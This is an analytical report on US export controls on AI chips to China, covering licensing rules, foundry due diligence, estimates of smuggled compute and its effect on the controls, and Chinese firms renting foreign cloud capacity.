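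Allocation therefore gives the selection reading its best support. A government can make chips scarcer or cheaper for everybody while knowing very little, and it can divide them between countries with export paperwork. To favour harmless users over harmful ones, it needs to know who the users are and what they run, and after delivery the buyer holds most of that information. BIS selects buyers without this knowledge under the January 2026 rule, but that does not disprove the need for it, because BIS has accepted the buyers' assurances instead and its selection will be only as reliable as those assurances.

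## Country-wide chip denial and how little it needs to see

Until January 2026, BIS refused nearly all Chinese buyers of powerful AI chips, so it rarely had to choose between them. Country-wide denial, meaning a ban or licence refusal that applies to a whole country whatever the individual buyer intends, is the strongest counterexample to the action reading. Unlike a factory subsidy, which makes compute a little cheaper for everyone, denial changed who in the world's second-largest economy could buy the best chips. American officials imposed it without knowing how many chips Chinese companies already had, where they kept them or what they ran on them.

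### A threshold, a destination and a parent company

On 7 October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require a licence to export chips above a set level of performance to China. The requirement also covered chips that foreign factories made using American technology, software or tools (BIS, 2025). Advanced chips are extremely hard to make without these, so the US government could control what a factory in Taiwan sold to a customer in Shanghai.

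Chip designers can aim just below a fixed threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) learned that some unrestricted chips could train AI models nearly as well as restricted ones, and it changed the threshold in October 2023. The same revision extended the licence requirement to more countries and began to consider who owned the buyer. Officials would presume denial, refusing a licence unless they had a strong reason to grant it, for exports to Macau and to countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The same presumption would apply to a buyer anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in one of those places.

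This headquarters test matters because large companies buy chips through subsidiaries. According to HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen*, a German-language news item, BIS rejected applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for more than 1.1 million chips for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. If BIS had looked only at the destination, it would have had to treat all three countries like China to stop these orders.

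| Information | Does an official need it to refuse a sale? |
|---|---|
| The chip's performance | Yes |
| The destination | Yes |
| The headquarters of the buyer and its ultimate parent | Yes |
| The number of chips already in the country | No |
| The sites where those chips are | No |
| The people and companies that use them | No |
| The programs they run | No |
| The buyer's intentions | No |

The three necessary facts concern a single sale, and the seller can usually supply them. The other facts would require knowledge of data centres inside China, whose operators have no duty to give BIS information.

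A firm ban may even leave officials with less information than before. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its policy in January 2026, it expected about 100 more licence applications a year, because exporters are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval. An exporter who expects a refusal has little reason to submit the buyer's name, the quantity and the address. This weakens the reply that officials learn something by acting at a chokepoint, because they learn it from the applications they receive.

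Denial is also fast. When companies complained in 2022 that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had given them too little time to prepare, the bureau replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key chipmaking tools and stockpile parts for supercomputers. Waiting to complete an inventory first would have given those buyers at least as much time.

### Lithography machines

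The October 2022 controls also covered chipmaking equipment, which has far fewer sellers to watch. A government that keeps ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines out of a country limits that country's chip production without tracing a single chip. Sastry and colleagues note that the machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so the country cannot quickly build its own.

Some equipment rules require more knowledge than country-wide chip denial does. BIS applied part of its controls according to what a factory made, so an exporter had to find out whether a Chinese customer was producing advanced chips or ordinary ones. This requires information from inside the factory, and the factory can change what it makes after the machine arrives. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), a think-tank report that argues against such sales, recommends barring all exports to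 China of immersion deep-ultraviolet machines, an older type that can still make AI chips. Exporters would no longer need to know what each factory produced, but factories that made only ordinary chips would also lose access to the machines.

IFP attributes China's low output of AI chips largely to existing American and allied controls on equipment. It estimates that in 2025 the United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's capacity for advanced processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, after adjusting for quality. IFP assumes that 12.5 per cent of Huawei dies are usable, the midpoint of estimates ranging from 5 to 20 per cent, against 60 per cent for American designs. Counting only usable dies multiplies the advantage by 4.8, to about 170 to 180 times. For high-bandwidth memory, IFP expects an American lead of about 70 times in 2026. These figures come largely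 from models of factory capacity, and an advocate of stricter controls chose among them, but the gap would still be very large if they were wrong by a factor of five.

### From refusal to rationing

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chip exports to China and Macau, but only for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, falls within the limit, while the B200, with about two and a half times as much, does not. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres outside China and Macau, so a Chinese company could have a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Beijing than for one in Kuala Lumpur.

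By mid-May, BIS had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but none had received any, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", as quoted in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

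That description was soon out of date. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the three months to October, then announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. In the same week, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again for five more countries and for foreign data centres that serve restricted customers (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

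The Chinese government had also not approved large imports, leaving about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales to China that quarter, which would come to only $4,000 per chip. An unofficial seller in mainland China was asking about $900,000 for a server with eight H200s. Either Nvidia had not booked most of the stockpile as sales to China that quarter, or one of the figures is wrong. Officials would have to resolve this discrepancy to ration chips, but not to refuse every sale.

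### Whether the controls bite

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, a share that has fallen over time and is smaller than that of any one of the top American cloud companies. The estimate omits smuggled chips, which Epoch AI considers potentially significant but unlikely to number in the millions needed to close much of the gap.

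IFP reports that Chinese technology companies also repeatedly name a shortage of AI chips as the greatest bottleneck in developing and deploying AI. These statements are weaker evidence than they look, because a company may complain about chips to win subsidies or to excuse a disappointing model.

Companies' attempts to buy chips are more convincing evidence. Between December 2025 and May 2026, exporters asked BIS for permission to ship 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China and received it for 879,000, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. If each of the 3.4 million counts as one H100, the requests came to more than three times the compute that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. Buyers who expect officials to cut their orders may ask for too much, so true demand was probably lower. But ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have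 also ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that the controls allow, at a combined list price above $35 billion, CNA reports. They would have had less reason to order these cards if they could freely buy better chips.

None of this measures how much compute the controls took away, because that depends on what China would have bought without them. Several other things changed at the same time, including a large increase in American companies' spending on data centres. If China's stock of chips doubles while the world's triples, China's share falls by a third even if nobody refuses to sell it chips.

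The Chinese government's restrictions make the comparison even harder. In 2025 it barred companies from buying two weakened Nvidia chips, the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, and in 2026 it held up the H200. The asking price of an H200 server in mainland China roughly tripled in the year to October 2026, even though the US relaxed its ban on that chip during that time. High prices therefore show that the chips are scarce, but not which government caused the scarcity.

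IFP puts China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls at 26 per cent. This is a rough baseline for how much AI compute China would own without the controls. It does not imply a quarter of the world's total, because the figure covers all of Nvidia's products, and Google and Amazon mostly rent out their own chips instead of selling them.

IFP tries to estimate the effect with scenarios for 2026. It counts chips in B300-equivalents, which work like H100e but use a newer Nvidia chip as the unit. American companies produce 6.89 million, of which buyers in the United States get 75 per cent if none go to China, and China produces 167,000. With a complete ban and no smuggling,

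US advantage = (0.75 × 6.89 million) ÷ 0.167 million ≈ 31

If smugglers take another 4 per cent of the planned American output to China, the advantage falls to about 12 to 1. If Nvidia instead sells moderate numbers of the B30A, a downgraded version of its Blackwell chips, the advantage falls to 4 to 1. These ratios describe chips acquired in one year, not total stocks, and they depend on IFP's assumptions about supply. They still cautiously suggest that denial can greatly reduce a country's compute even when some chips get through. The controls since 2022 very probably did so, though nobody can say by how much.

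### Front companies at the foundry

A ban on chip exports does not directly limit the chips a country makes for itself. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the leading source of AI computing power in China by rated performance, partly because official Nvidia shipments had paused. But IFP cites five analysts' estimates that put Huawei's volumes that year at only 1 to 4 per cent of American output.

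Some of this production relied on foreign components. IFP reports that every Huawei AI chip analysts are known to have taken apart contained processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, which Huawei had stockpiled before the US tightened its restrictions. IFP considers it possible that China had not yet mass-produced such chips entirely by itself.

A foundry in Taiwan could make restricted dies for a buyer it was not supposed to serve because foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, depend on their customers to describe the product. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes persistent attempts by Chinese and other companies to get around the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. A customer could also misstate what a chip can do, and the contract might forbid the foundry to study the design file. Even if the foundry studied the file, it could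 have trouble judging the chip's performance from it.

The customer could also split the work between two companies. In 2023, BIS told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. A customer could order a die just under that transistor count and have another company package it into a product above the legal threshold. The foundry would see nothing suspicious in the die and might never see the finished product. BIS calls this a "lack of visibility" into performance, the most basic fact on which denial depends.

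In January 2025, BIS responded with a foundry due-diligence rule, which reverses the burden of proof. Foundries and packaging companies need a licence to export certain advanced logic chips anywhere in the world, unless a chip designer or packaging company approved by BIS vouches for the chip. For a transitional period, a designer without approval can also vouch for it if the designer is based in Taiwan or certain partner countries, has no parent company in China, and agrees to supply information, which the foundry must report to BIS. Since 13 April 2026, such a designer must also have applied for BIS approval, and it loses this temporary status 180 days after applying.

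BIS therefore handled missing information at the foundry much as it had for users in China. It restricted everyone by default and made exceptions for those it could check. This method suits a foundry better than a country because honest designers can apply to join the approved list, whereas Chinese laboratories are restricted by nationality even if they are honest.

### What it costs to refuse everyone

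Sastry and colleagues regard targeting whole countries as necessary, but they also list several drawbacks. Harmless users lose access, and they may include scientists whose work would have benefited the country imposing the controls. The targeted country has more reason to build its own chip industry, and companies in democracies lose revenue. International tension rises, and researchers from certain backgrounds may feel that the controls are aimed at them personally rather than at harmful uses.

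Nvidia's figures give some idea of the commercial cost. The company once had about 95 per cent of China's market for advanced chips, and China provided 13 per cent of its revenue, according to Khaleej Times. IFP's figure of 26 per cent is from before the first controls. Controls can also affect buyers they were not meant to restrict. One company warned in comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security that firms unable to follow the complicated rules would refuse lawful sales to be safe.

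Whether these costs are worth bearing depends on how well officials could choose between buyers if they tried. An example with invented numbers shows what the decision turns on. Suppose 1,000 companies want chips and 50 of them are dangerous. A screening system catches 80 per cent of the dangerous buyers and wrongly blocks 5 per cent of the other 950. It therefore misses 10 dangerous buyers and blocks 47.5 harmless ones on average. Let H be the harm from supplying one dangerous buyer and V the value of one lawful sale. Then

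cost of refusing everyone = 950V

cost of screening = 10H + 47.5V

Refusing everyone is better when 10H is greater than 902.5V, or when one missed dangerous buyer does more harm than about 90 lawful sales do good. For N buyers, of whom D are dangerous, with a share c of the dangerous ones caught and a share f of the harmless ones blocked, the break-even point is

H ÷ V = [(N − D) × (1 − f)] ÷ [D × (1 − c)]

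| Dangerous buyers caught | Harmless buyers blocked | Refusing everyone is better if one miss outweighs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no screening) | 0% | 19 lawful sales |
| 50% | 5% | 36 |
| 80% | 5% | 90 |
| 80% | 1% | 94 |
| 90% | 5% | 181 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
| 99% | 5% | 1,805 |

The numbers are illustrative, but the pattern holds more generally. Halving the share of dangerous buyers who slip through doubles the break-even point, while cutting wrongful refusals from 5 to 1 per cent hardly moves it. Better information about buyers therefore makes a blanket ban harder to justify, unless the possible harm is so large that letting even 1 per cent of dangerous buyers through is too risky.

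The comparison so far assumes that a refused buyer gets nothing. If half of the refused dangerous buyers obtain chips illegally, 25 dangerous buyers still get chips under a total ban. Under screening, 30 do, including the 10 it missed and half of the 40 it caught. The ban now stops only five more dangerous buyers than screening does, and the break-even point rises from about 90 lawful sales to about 180.

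BIS has not published a catch rate, and the licences it granted in early 2026 suggest that it would struggle to calculate one. Of the 879,000 chips it approved, 272,000 were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* reports that Tencent had been on the Pentagon's list of companies linked to China's military since January 2025. The Pentagon briefly listed the other three in February 2026, withdrew that list, and named them again in June, after BIS had approved their licences. BIS did refuse most of Alibaba's request, approving 75,000 of roughly 950,000 chips, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

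When these approvals were granted, two parts of the same government had no shared view of which buyers were dangerous. Without one, nobody can count how many dangerous buyers the screening missed. The approvals do not prove that the screening failed, because the Pentagon's list does not ban exports and, as HeadTopics points out, being on it is not evidence that a company has used its chips for military purposes.

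The sum also assumes that the danger lies with particular buyers. If Beijing could requisition any company's chips, all 1,000 buyers would be potential military suppliers and screening them would achieve little. Screening also achieves little under IFP's reasoning, because IFP wants the United States to have as large a lead as possible in total compute, and chips for a harmless Chinese company reduce that lead as much as chips for a dangerous one. Refusing the harmless company is then part of the aim, although its researchers lose just as much.

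### Rough totals are still necessary

A government that denies chips to a whole country does not need to know who uses them there or for what, but without that knowledge it also blocks harmless buyers. Officials must still be able to recognise a restricted chip and identify the company behind an order, which the shell companies made difficult. They also have to learn when the threshold has become outdated, as BIS did in 2023.

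To decide whether a ban is still worthwhile, officials need only a rough estimate of how many chips reach the country anyway and how many it makes. In IFP's scenarios for 2026, the American advantage is 31-fold without smuggling and about 12-fold if smugglers take 4 per cent of output. If the true figure were 4 per cent but analysts estimated 2 or 8 per cent, they would put the advantage at 17-fold or 7-fold, with IFP's other assumptions unchanged. From either estimate, officials could conclude that the ban was leaking badly and that the United States was still well ahead. Analysts could make such an estimate from sales figures, factory capacity and known smuggling cases, without a register of every chip.

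## How many chips escape when they cannot be followed

Several analysts have estimated how much compute has been smuggled into China, but their estimates are highly uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Analysts broadly agree on how the chips reach China, but nobody has a record of where they go after the first sale.

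### Where the record breaks

Diversion usually starts with a sale that looks lawful. A company in a country with looser restrictions buys servers and tells the seller it will use them itself. It then resells them or ships them elsewhere, often through further intermediaries, until they reach a buyer in China. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist model two versions of this in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In one, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up working cloud companies, which buy large numbers directly from server makers or chip designers and divert only some of them. These cloud companies are harder to spot because they may have real data centres and real customers.

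Chinese customs may record the servers when they arrive, and sellers can advertise them openly because, according to Epoch AI, China does not prohibit the sale of chips that are under US export controls. The gap in the records comes earlier, when the servers are resold privately in a country whose officials may have no duty to look for the invoice. Singapore, for example, does not enforce unilateral American export controls, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. But it does prosecute fraud, and its police have charged four people and four companies over allegedly false claims about who would use servers from suppliers including Dell and Supermicro.

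In November 2026, Bloomberg reporters traced one of Nvidia's GB300 racks, a cabinet with 72 Blackwell chips, to a data centre in Shanghai. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Chinese company had offered the rack as security for a bank loan, and the lender's filings gave the rack's serial number. The reporters entered the number in a public warranty database and learned that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built the rack. Gigabyte declined to say who had first bought it or when, so the reporters did not learn how it had reached Shanghai.

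Even an intermediary's own files may not show where its chips went or who uses them. Reuters examined documents covering 110 internal contracts of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US authorities are investigating. The contracts were worth $13.3 billion, but the documents do not identify the final users of the computing power or show whether any hardware reached China, according to Sostav's *Megaspeed, оказавшаяся в центре скандала, заключила контракты на $13,3 млрд*, a Russian account of the Reuters report. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing.

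### Working up from the known cases

Epoch AI makes two estimates and then combines them. The first starts from diversions that prosecutors or journalists alleged in 2024 and 2025, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nearly 90% of this. Prosecutors allege that people linked to Supermicro conspired to divert servers worth $2.5 billion, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100e. Megaspeed accounts for another 111,000 H100e. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

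The missing 50,000 chips are not proof of smuggling, because new servers can spend months in transit or in storage. Epoch AI allows for anything between none of them and all of them having gone to China. For Supermicro, where the evidence is stronger, it assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion did. It also takes off about a fifth for errors in the reporting generally, then scales up the result for the cases that nobody has discovered. In simplified form,

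smuggled compute = alleged diversions × share that is real and reached China ÷ share of diversion that becomes known

Epoch AI runs thousands of simulations with different values, but a hand calculation gives similar results. Adding three-quarters of the Supermicro figure, half of the Megaspeed figure and all of the smaller cases, and then subtracting a fifth, gives about 153,000 H100e. If a quarter of all diversion becomes known, which is Epoch AI's median assumption, the total is about 610,000. If only a tenth becomes known, it is 1.5 million, and if four-fifths does, it is 190,000. Epoch AI's simulations give a median of 530,000 and a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million, so nearly all the uncertainty on this side could come from the detection rate.

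Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI based its figure partly on estimates that 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud is detected. It reasons that investigators who catch a repeat offender also learn about the earlier shipments. This is plausible for a company with years of orders on its books, but less so for a trader who moves a few dozen chips and disappears. Epoch AI also gives the range as 10 to 80 per cent in its main text but 10 to 60 per cent in a note.

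In late 2026, The Information alleged that a network linked to Megaspeed had helped move around 240,000 chips into China, mostly H100s and H200s, worth at least $7.5 billion. Reuters could not verify this, according to Outlook India. If it is true, this one network helped move almost as much compute as all the cases on Epoch AI's list combined. But the estimated total would not necessarily rise, because Epoch AI already assumes that most smuggling was still hidden in April 2026, and the allegations may have revealed some of it.

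For the second estimate, which is based on the Chinese resale market, Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. Reporters for the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* each found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. The *Journal* spoke to 25 of them and the *Times* to 11. The volume per seller is much less certain. Following the CNAS model, Epoch AI uses a range of 204 to 12,000 chips a year, and allows for even larger sellers in the months of 2025 when the US government blocked sales of the H20. The resulting median is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Sellers may exaggerate their stock to attract customers, and several may be offering the same shipment.

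Combining the two estimates makes the result look somewhat more certain than it is. The combined range starts at 290,000, which is higher than the bottom of either estimate alone, because the average of two uncertain numbers is less likely to be extreme. The higher starting point would be justified if the estimates were independent, but some of the same cases appear in both. Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the total is above 300,000, although each estimate alone leaves more than a 5 per cent chance that it is lower.

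### Comparing the estimates

Grunewald and Fist estimate for CNAS that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They built the estimate from the two smuggling routes in their model, using press reports of order sizes and numbers of front companies where these exist. As a check, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for chips under US controls. Where sellers stated their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and listings of individual cards averaged 400, which implied roughly 100,000 H100s in total. CNAS describes this data as patchy and probably unreliable.

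The median of 140,000 is in physical chips over one year, while Epoch AI's 660,000 is in H100e over two, so the two figures are not comparable as they stand. Epoch AI has converted the main estimates to a common basis, including one for 2025 by an analyst at ChinaTalk. The ranges in brackets are 90 per cent intervals.

| Year | Source | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
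| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The CNAS and Epoch AI medians for 2024 differ by about a quarter in chips and by about half in H100e. CNAS assumed that a third of the smuggled chips were A100s, an older, weaker model, while Epoch AI assumed about a sixth. The choice of unit also changes the trend. By Epoch AI's medians, smugglers moved two-thirds more chips in 2025 than in 2024, but three times as much computing power, because about half of the 2025 chips were Blackwells.

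The medians are close, but that is weak evidence that they are right. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure and projected it forward, and Epoch AI based its resale estimate on the CNAS method. All three also depend on many of the same press reports. If those reports misrepresented the market, all three estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

### Servers that left Malaysia without being exported

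Customs statistics are a more independent check. When goods move between two countries, both should record the trade, so their records can be compared. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

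At the prices in Epoch AI's list of cases, $3.2 billion would buy roughly 130,000 H100e if spent on H100s, or 180,000 if spent on the mix of chips in Supermicro's servers. That is between a fifth and just over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling, and it comes from a single country. Chinese importers would plausibly declare the servers correctly, since they had less to fear from Chinese customs than the exporters had from Malaysian customs.

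But trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons. One country may record where a product was made while the other records where it went next, so servers that travelled through Hong Kong could appear in China's figures for Malaysia but not in Malaysia's for China. The two customs services may also put the same machine in different categories, and some of the servers may not be AI servers. The comparison therefore makes smuggling through Malaysia on this scale more believable, but it doesn't show how much took place.

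Counting only documented shipments gives a far smaller number. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. Even at $20,000 a chip, those shipments would have held fewer than 700 chips, about 0.1% of the estimated total of 660,000. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips in about half a year. It writes that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

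### Nvidia's denials

Nvidia disputes the premise of all these estimates, that its chips are being smuggled. In July 2025, the *Financial Times*, citing sales contracts and people with knowledge of the deals, reported that Chinese distributors had sold more than $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips in three months. Nvidia had long insisted that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, a repost of that report. The company has since told The Information that it had seen no evidence of smuggling and called such claims "far-fetched", according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*. Its chief executive once said that its largest systems were too big to smuggle, but a GB300 rack, which can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, ended up in Shanghai.

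Nvidia may know more than any outsider about who first buys its chips, and it inspects some customers' sites. After a resale, it relies on what the customer shows it. It also has a commercial interest in low estimates of smuggling, because it has lobbied Washington to allow more sales to China, and evidence of large-scale smuggling would strengthen the case for tighter rules.

In December 2025, Megaspeed said that BIS, a Malaysian ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites in the previous six months and found no evidence of illegal transfers (Hindustan Times, *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China*). A BIS official had already visited one of its data centres in Malaysia in September 2024. American officials worried afterwards that Nvidia hardware there was still in its original boxes and might be shipped on after the inspection. They also suspected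 that some chips had already gone to China but had no conclusive proof, as the Arabic article *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا* reports from the *New York Times*. In November 2026, the US Justice and Commerce departments said that they had been investigating the company since 2024 (LB.ua, *Bloomberg*, 2026). They had still not said publicly whether the 50,000 chips were missing.

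### How prosecutors and reporters found out

Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston-area businessman, received the first American conviction for diverting AI chips, according to the prosecutor. He and his company, Hao Global, bought Nvidia chips from a North Carolina supplier and sent or tried to send them abroad with false shipping documents. The scheme involved $160 million in hardware. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that the evidence prosecutors described was mainly financial. Hao Global had almost no assets of its own, but it had received more than $50 million from companies and people with ties to China. Investigators seized chips worth millions of dollars and stopped about $100 million worth from leaving. Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips from this case as having reached China.

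The Supermicro case involves about eighty times as much computing power. Prosecutors say that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and that intermediaries sent many of them on to China. At least $510 million worth went there in a few weeks in April and May 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. At Epoch AI's conversion rate for the whole case, those servers equal about 29,000 H100e, nearly enough for the hypothetical 10^26-operation run.

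In December 2025, a Commerce Department officer went to inspect the servers at a site where they were supposedly in storage. According to the indictment, as summarised in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, the real servers had already gone to China, and a broker had helped to set up non-working copies in their place. Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations. The broker pleaded guilty in October 2026. A Supermicro co-founder pleaded not guilty, and Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gave 2 November as the start of his trial. Supermicro itself is not a defendant.

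Epoch AI notes that BIS put a hold on shipments to the Southeast Asian buyer long before prosecutors made the allegations public, so BIS already suspected the buyer. But prosecutors, who date the start of the scheme to around October 2023, brought charges only in March 2026. Any estimate based on public cases in the meantime would have missed half of the alleged diversion that Epoch AI now counts.

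Malaysia comes closest to catching chips by tracking them. In March 2025 its trade minister said that Washington wanted it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, Fortune (2025) reported, and Malaysia later began to require permits to export American AI chips or move them through its territory. On 15 October 2026, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport found 30 AI servers in a consignment declared as electrical parts. They had seized 72 others in June, and believed the same syndicate was behind five attempts, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). If each server held eight chips, a common number, the two seizures came to about 800 chips. The officers could inspect this shipment because it passed through an airport, but they would have had no such opportunity with servers already in a Malaysian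 data centre that later left by another route.

### A third of China's compute, 3 per cent of the world's

To see how much the smuggling matters to China, one has to know how much compute China has without it. Epoch AI equates its nearly 300,000 H100e of alleged diversions with about a quarter of what China had imported lawfully or made itself, which implies a lawful and domestic stock of about 1.2 million. The share of smuggled chips in China's total is then

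smuggled share = smuggled H100e ÷ (smuggled H100e + 1.2 million)

Smuggled chips are already part of the world total of about 20 million H100e, because somebody bought them from Nvidia. Smuggling therefore moves compute from the rest of the world to China without changing the total.

| Estimate | Smuggled H100e | Smuggled share of China's compute | Smuggled share of world compute | China's share of world compute | Ratio of compute elsewhere to compute in China |
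|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smuggling | 0 | 0% | 0% | 6% | 16 to 1 |
| Low | 290,000 | 19% | 1.5% | 7% | 12 to 1 |
| Median | 660,000 | 35% | 3.3% | 9% | 10 to 1 |
| High | 1.6 million | 57% | 8% | 14% | 6 to 1 |

At the median, smuggled chips increased China's compute by more than half but made up only about one in thirty of the world's H100e. The increase was so large because China's lawful supply was small. Epoch AI's other estimate of that supply is that Chinese companies owned about one million H100e at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Using that estimate raises the smuggled shares of China's compute to 22, 40 and 62 per cent.

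CNAS estimated a lower share for 2024, with smuggled chips making up between 1 and 40 per cent of the training capacity China acquired that year and a median estimate of 10 per cent. Chinese companies could still buy H20s legally at the time, and CNAS expected the smuggled share to grow after Washington restricted H20 sales in April 2025.

In principle, 660,000 H100e would be enough for twenty of the hypothetical 10^26-operation runs at once. But a training run needs its chips in one place or closely connected, and much of the resale trade is in small lots. One seller told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time, so a developer would need more than a hundred such orders for a single run. Diversion by a cloud company that already has thousands of matching servers is a more direct route to a large model. According to HeadTopics, The Information reported in December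 2025 that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had used thousands of smuggled chips to develop a new model. DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment.

### What officials can't tell about the ban

For any assumed level of Chinese compute without a ban, the share of the intended reduction that smuggling undid is

share undone = smuggled compute ÷ (China's compute without a ban − its lawful and domestic compute)

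If China would have had 4 million H100e without the ban, a fifth of the world's stock, then the ban was meant to keep out 2.8 million. Smugglers brought in 10, 24 or 57 per cent of that amount at the low, median and high estimates. If China would have had only 3 million, the shares rise to 16, 37 and 89 per cent. Both baselines are assumptions, and the calculation leaves out any effect of the ban on China's own production. On these assumptions, the ban may have kept as much as nine-tenths of its intended effect or as little as about one-tenth.

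This is good evidence for the assessment reading. Four years after the US government imposed the ban, nobody outside government could say how much smuggling had reduced its effect. Intelligence agencies may have better figures than they publish. The Straits Times reports that American officials have publicly described the trade as worth billions of dollars. At Epoch AI's conversion rate for Supermicro's servers, the low estimate is worth about $5 billion and the high one about $28 billion, so the officials' description barely narrows the range.

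Even the high estimate leaves China far behind the rest of the world, but officials cannot tell from these estimates whether last year's enforcement worked. Epoch AI's medians suggest that the volume of smuggled compute tripled between 2024 and 2025, but worldwide sales of AI compute were growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the ranges for the two years overlap. Counting prosecutions would not help much, since a rise could mean more smuggling or better detection.

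A fall in smuggling would not prove success, because a Chinese company that finds smuggled chips too expensive or too risky can rent computing power in Malaysia instead. Epoch AI leaves out chips abroad that Chinese customers use over a network.

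## Rented chips and the problem of knowing who trains what

A company can rent access to chips it is barred from buying, while the chips stay in the building named on their export papers. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). American controls barred Nvidia from selling those chips to Tencent, but the deal provided access without a sale. By total processing performance (TPP), the chips equal about 34,000 H100s, slightly more than the hypothetical run of 10^26 operations needs. An inspector visiting the Japanese provider could have found every chip at its declared location even if Tencent was using all of them.

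Remote access, the use of chips in someone else's data centre over a network, leaves no customs record because only data crosses the border. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through foreign cloud services. Chinese customers have also reserved much of the region's planned capacity on contracts of five to seven years. In May 2026, Carnegie described such deals as neither secret nor illegal, but BIS has since disputed this.

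### How much Chinese companies rent

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. King calculates the upper figure by subtraction, starting with Epoch AI's data on chip sales.

| Step | H100e remaining |
|---|---|
| AI chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 | about 20 million |
| Without sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips | about 16 million |
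| Without the compute that American frontier laboratories use at cloud providers | about 11 million |
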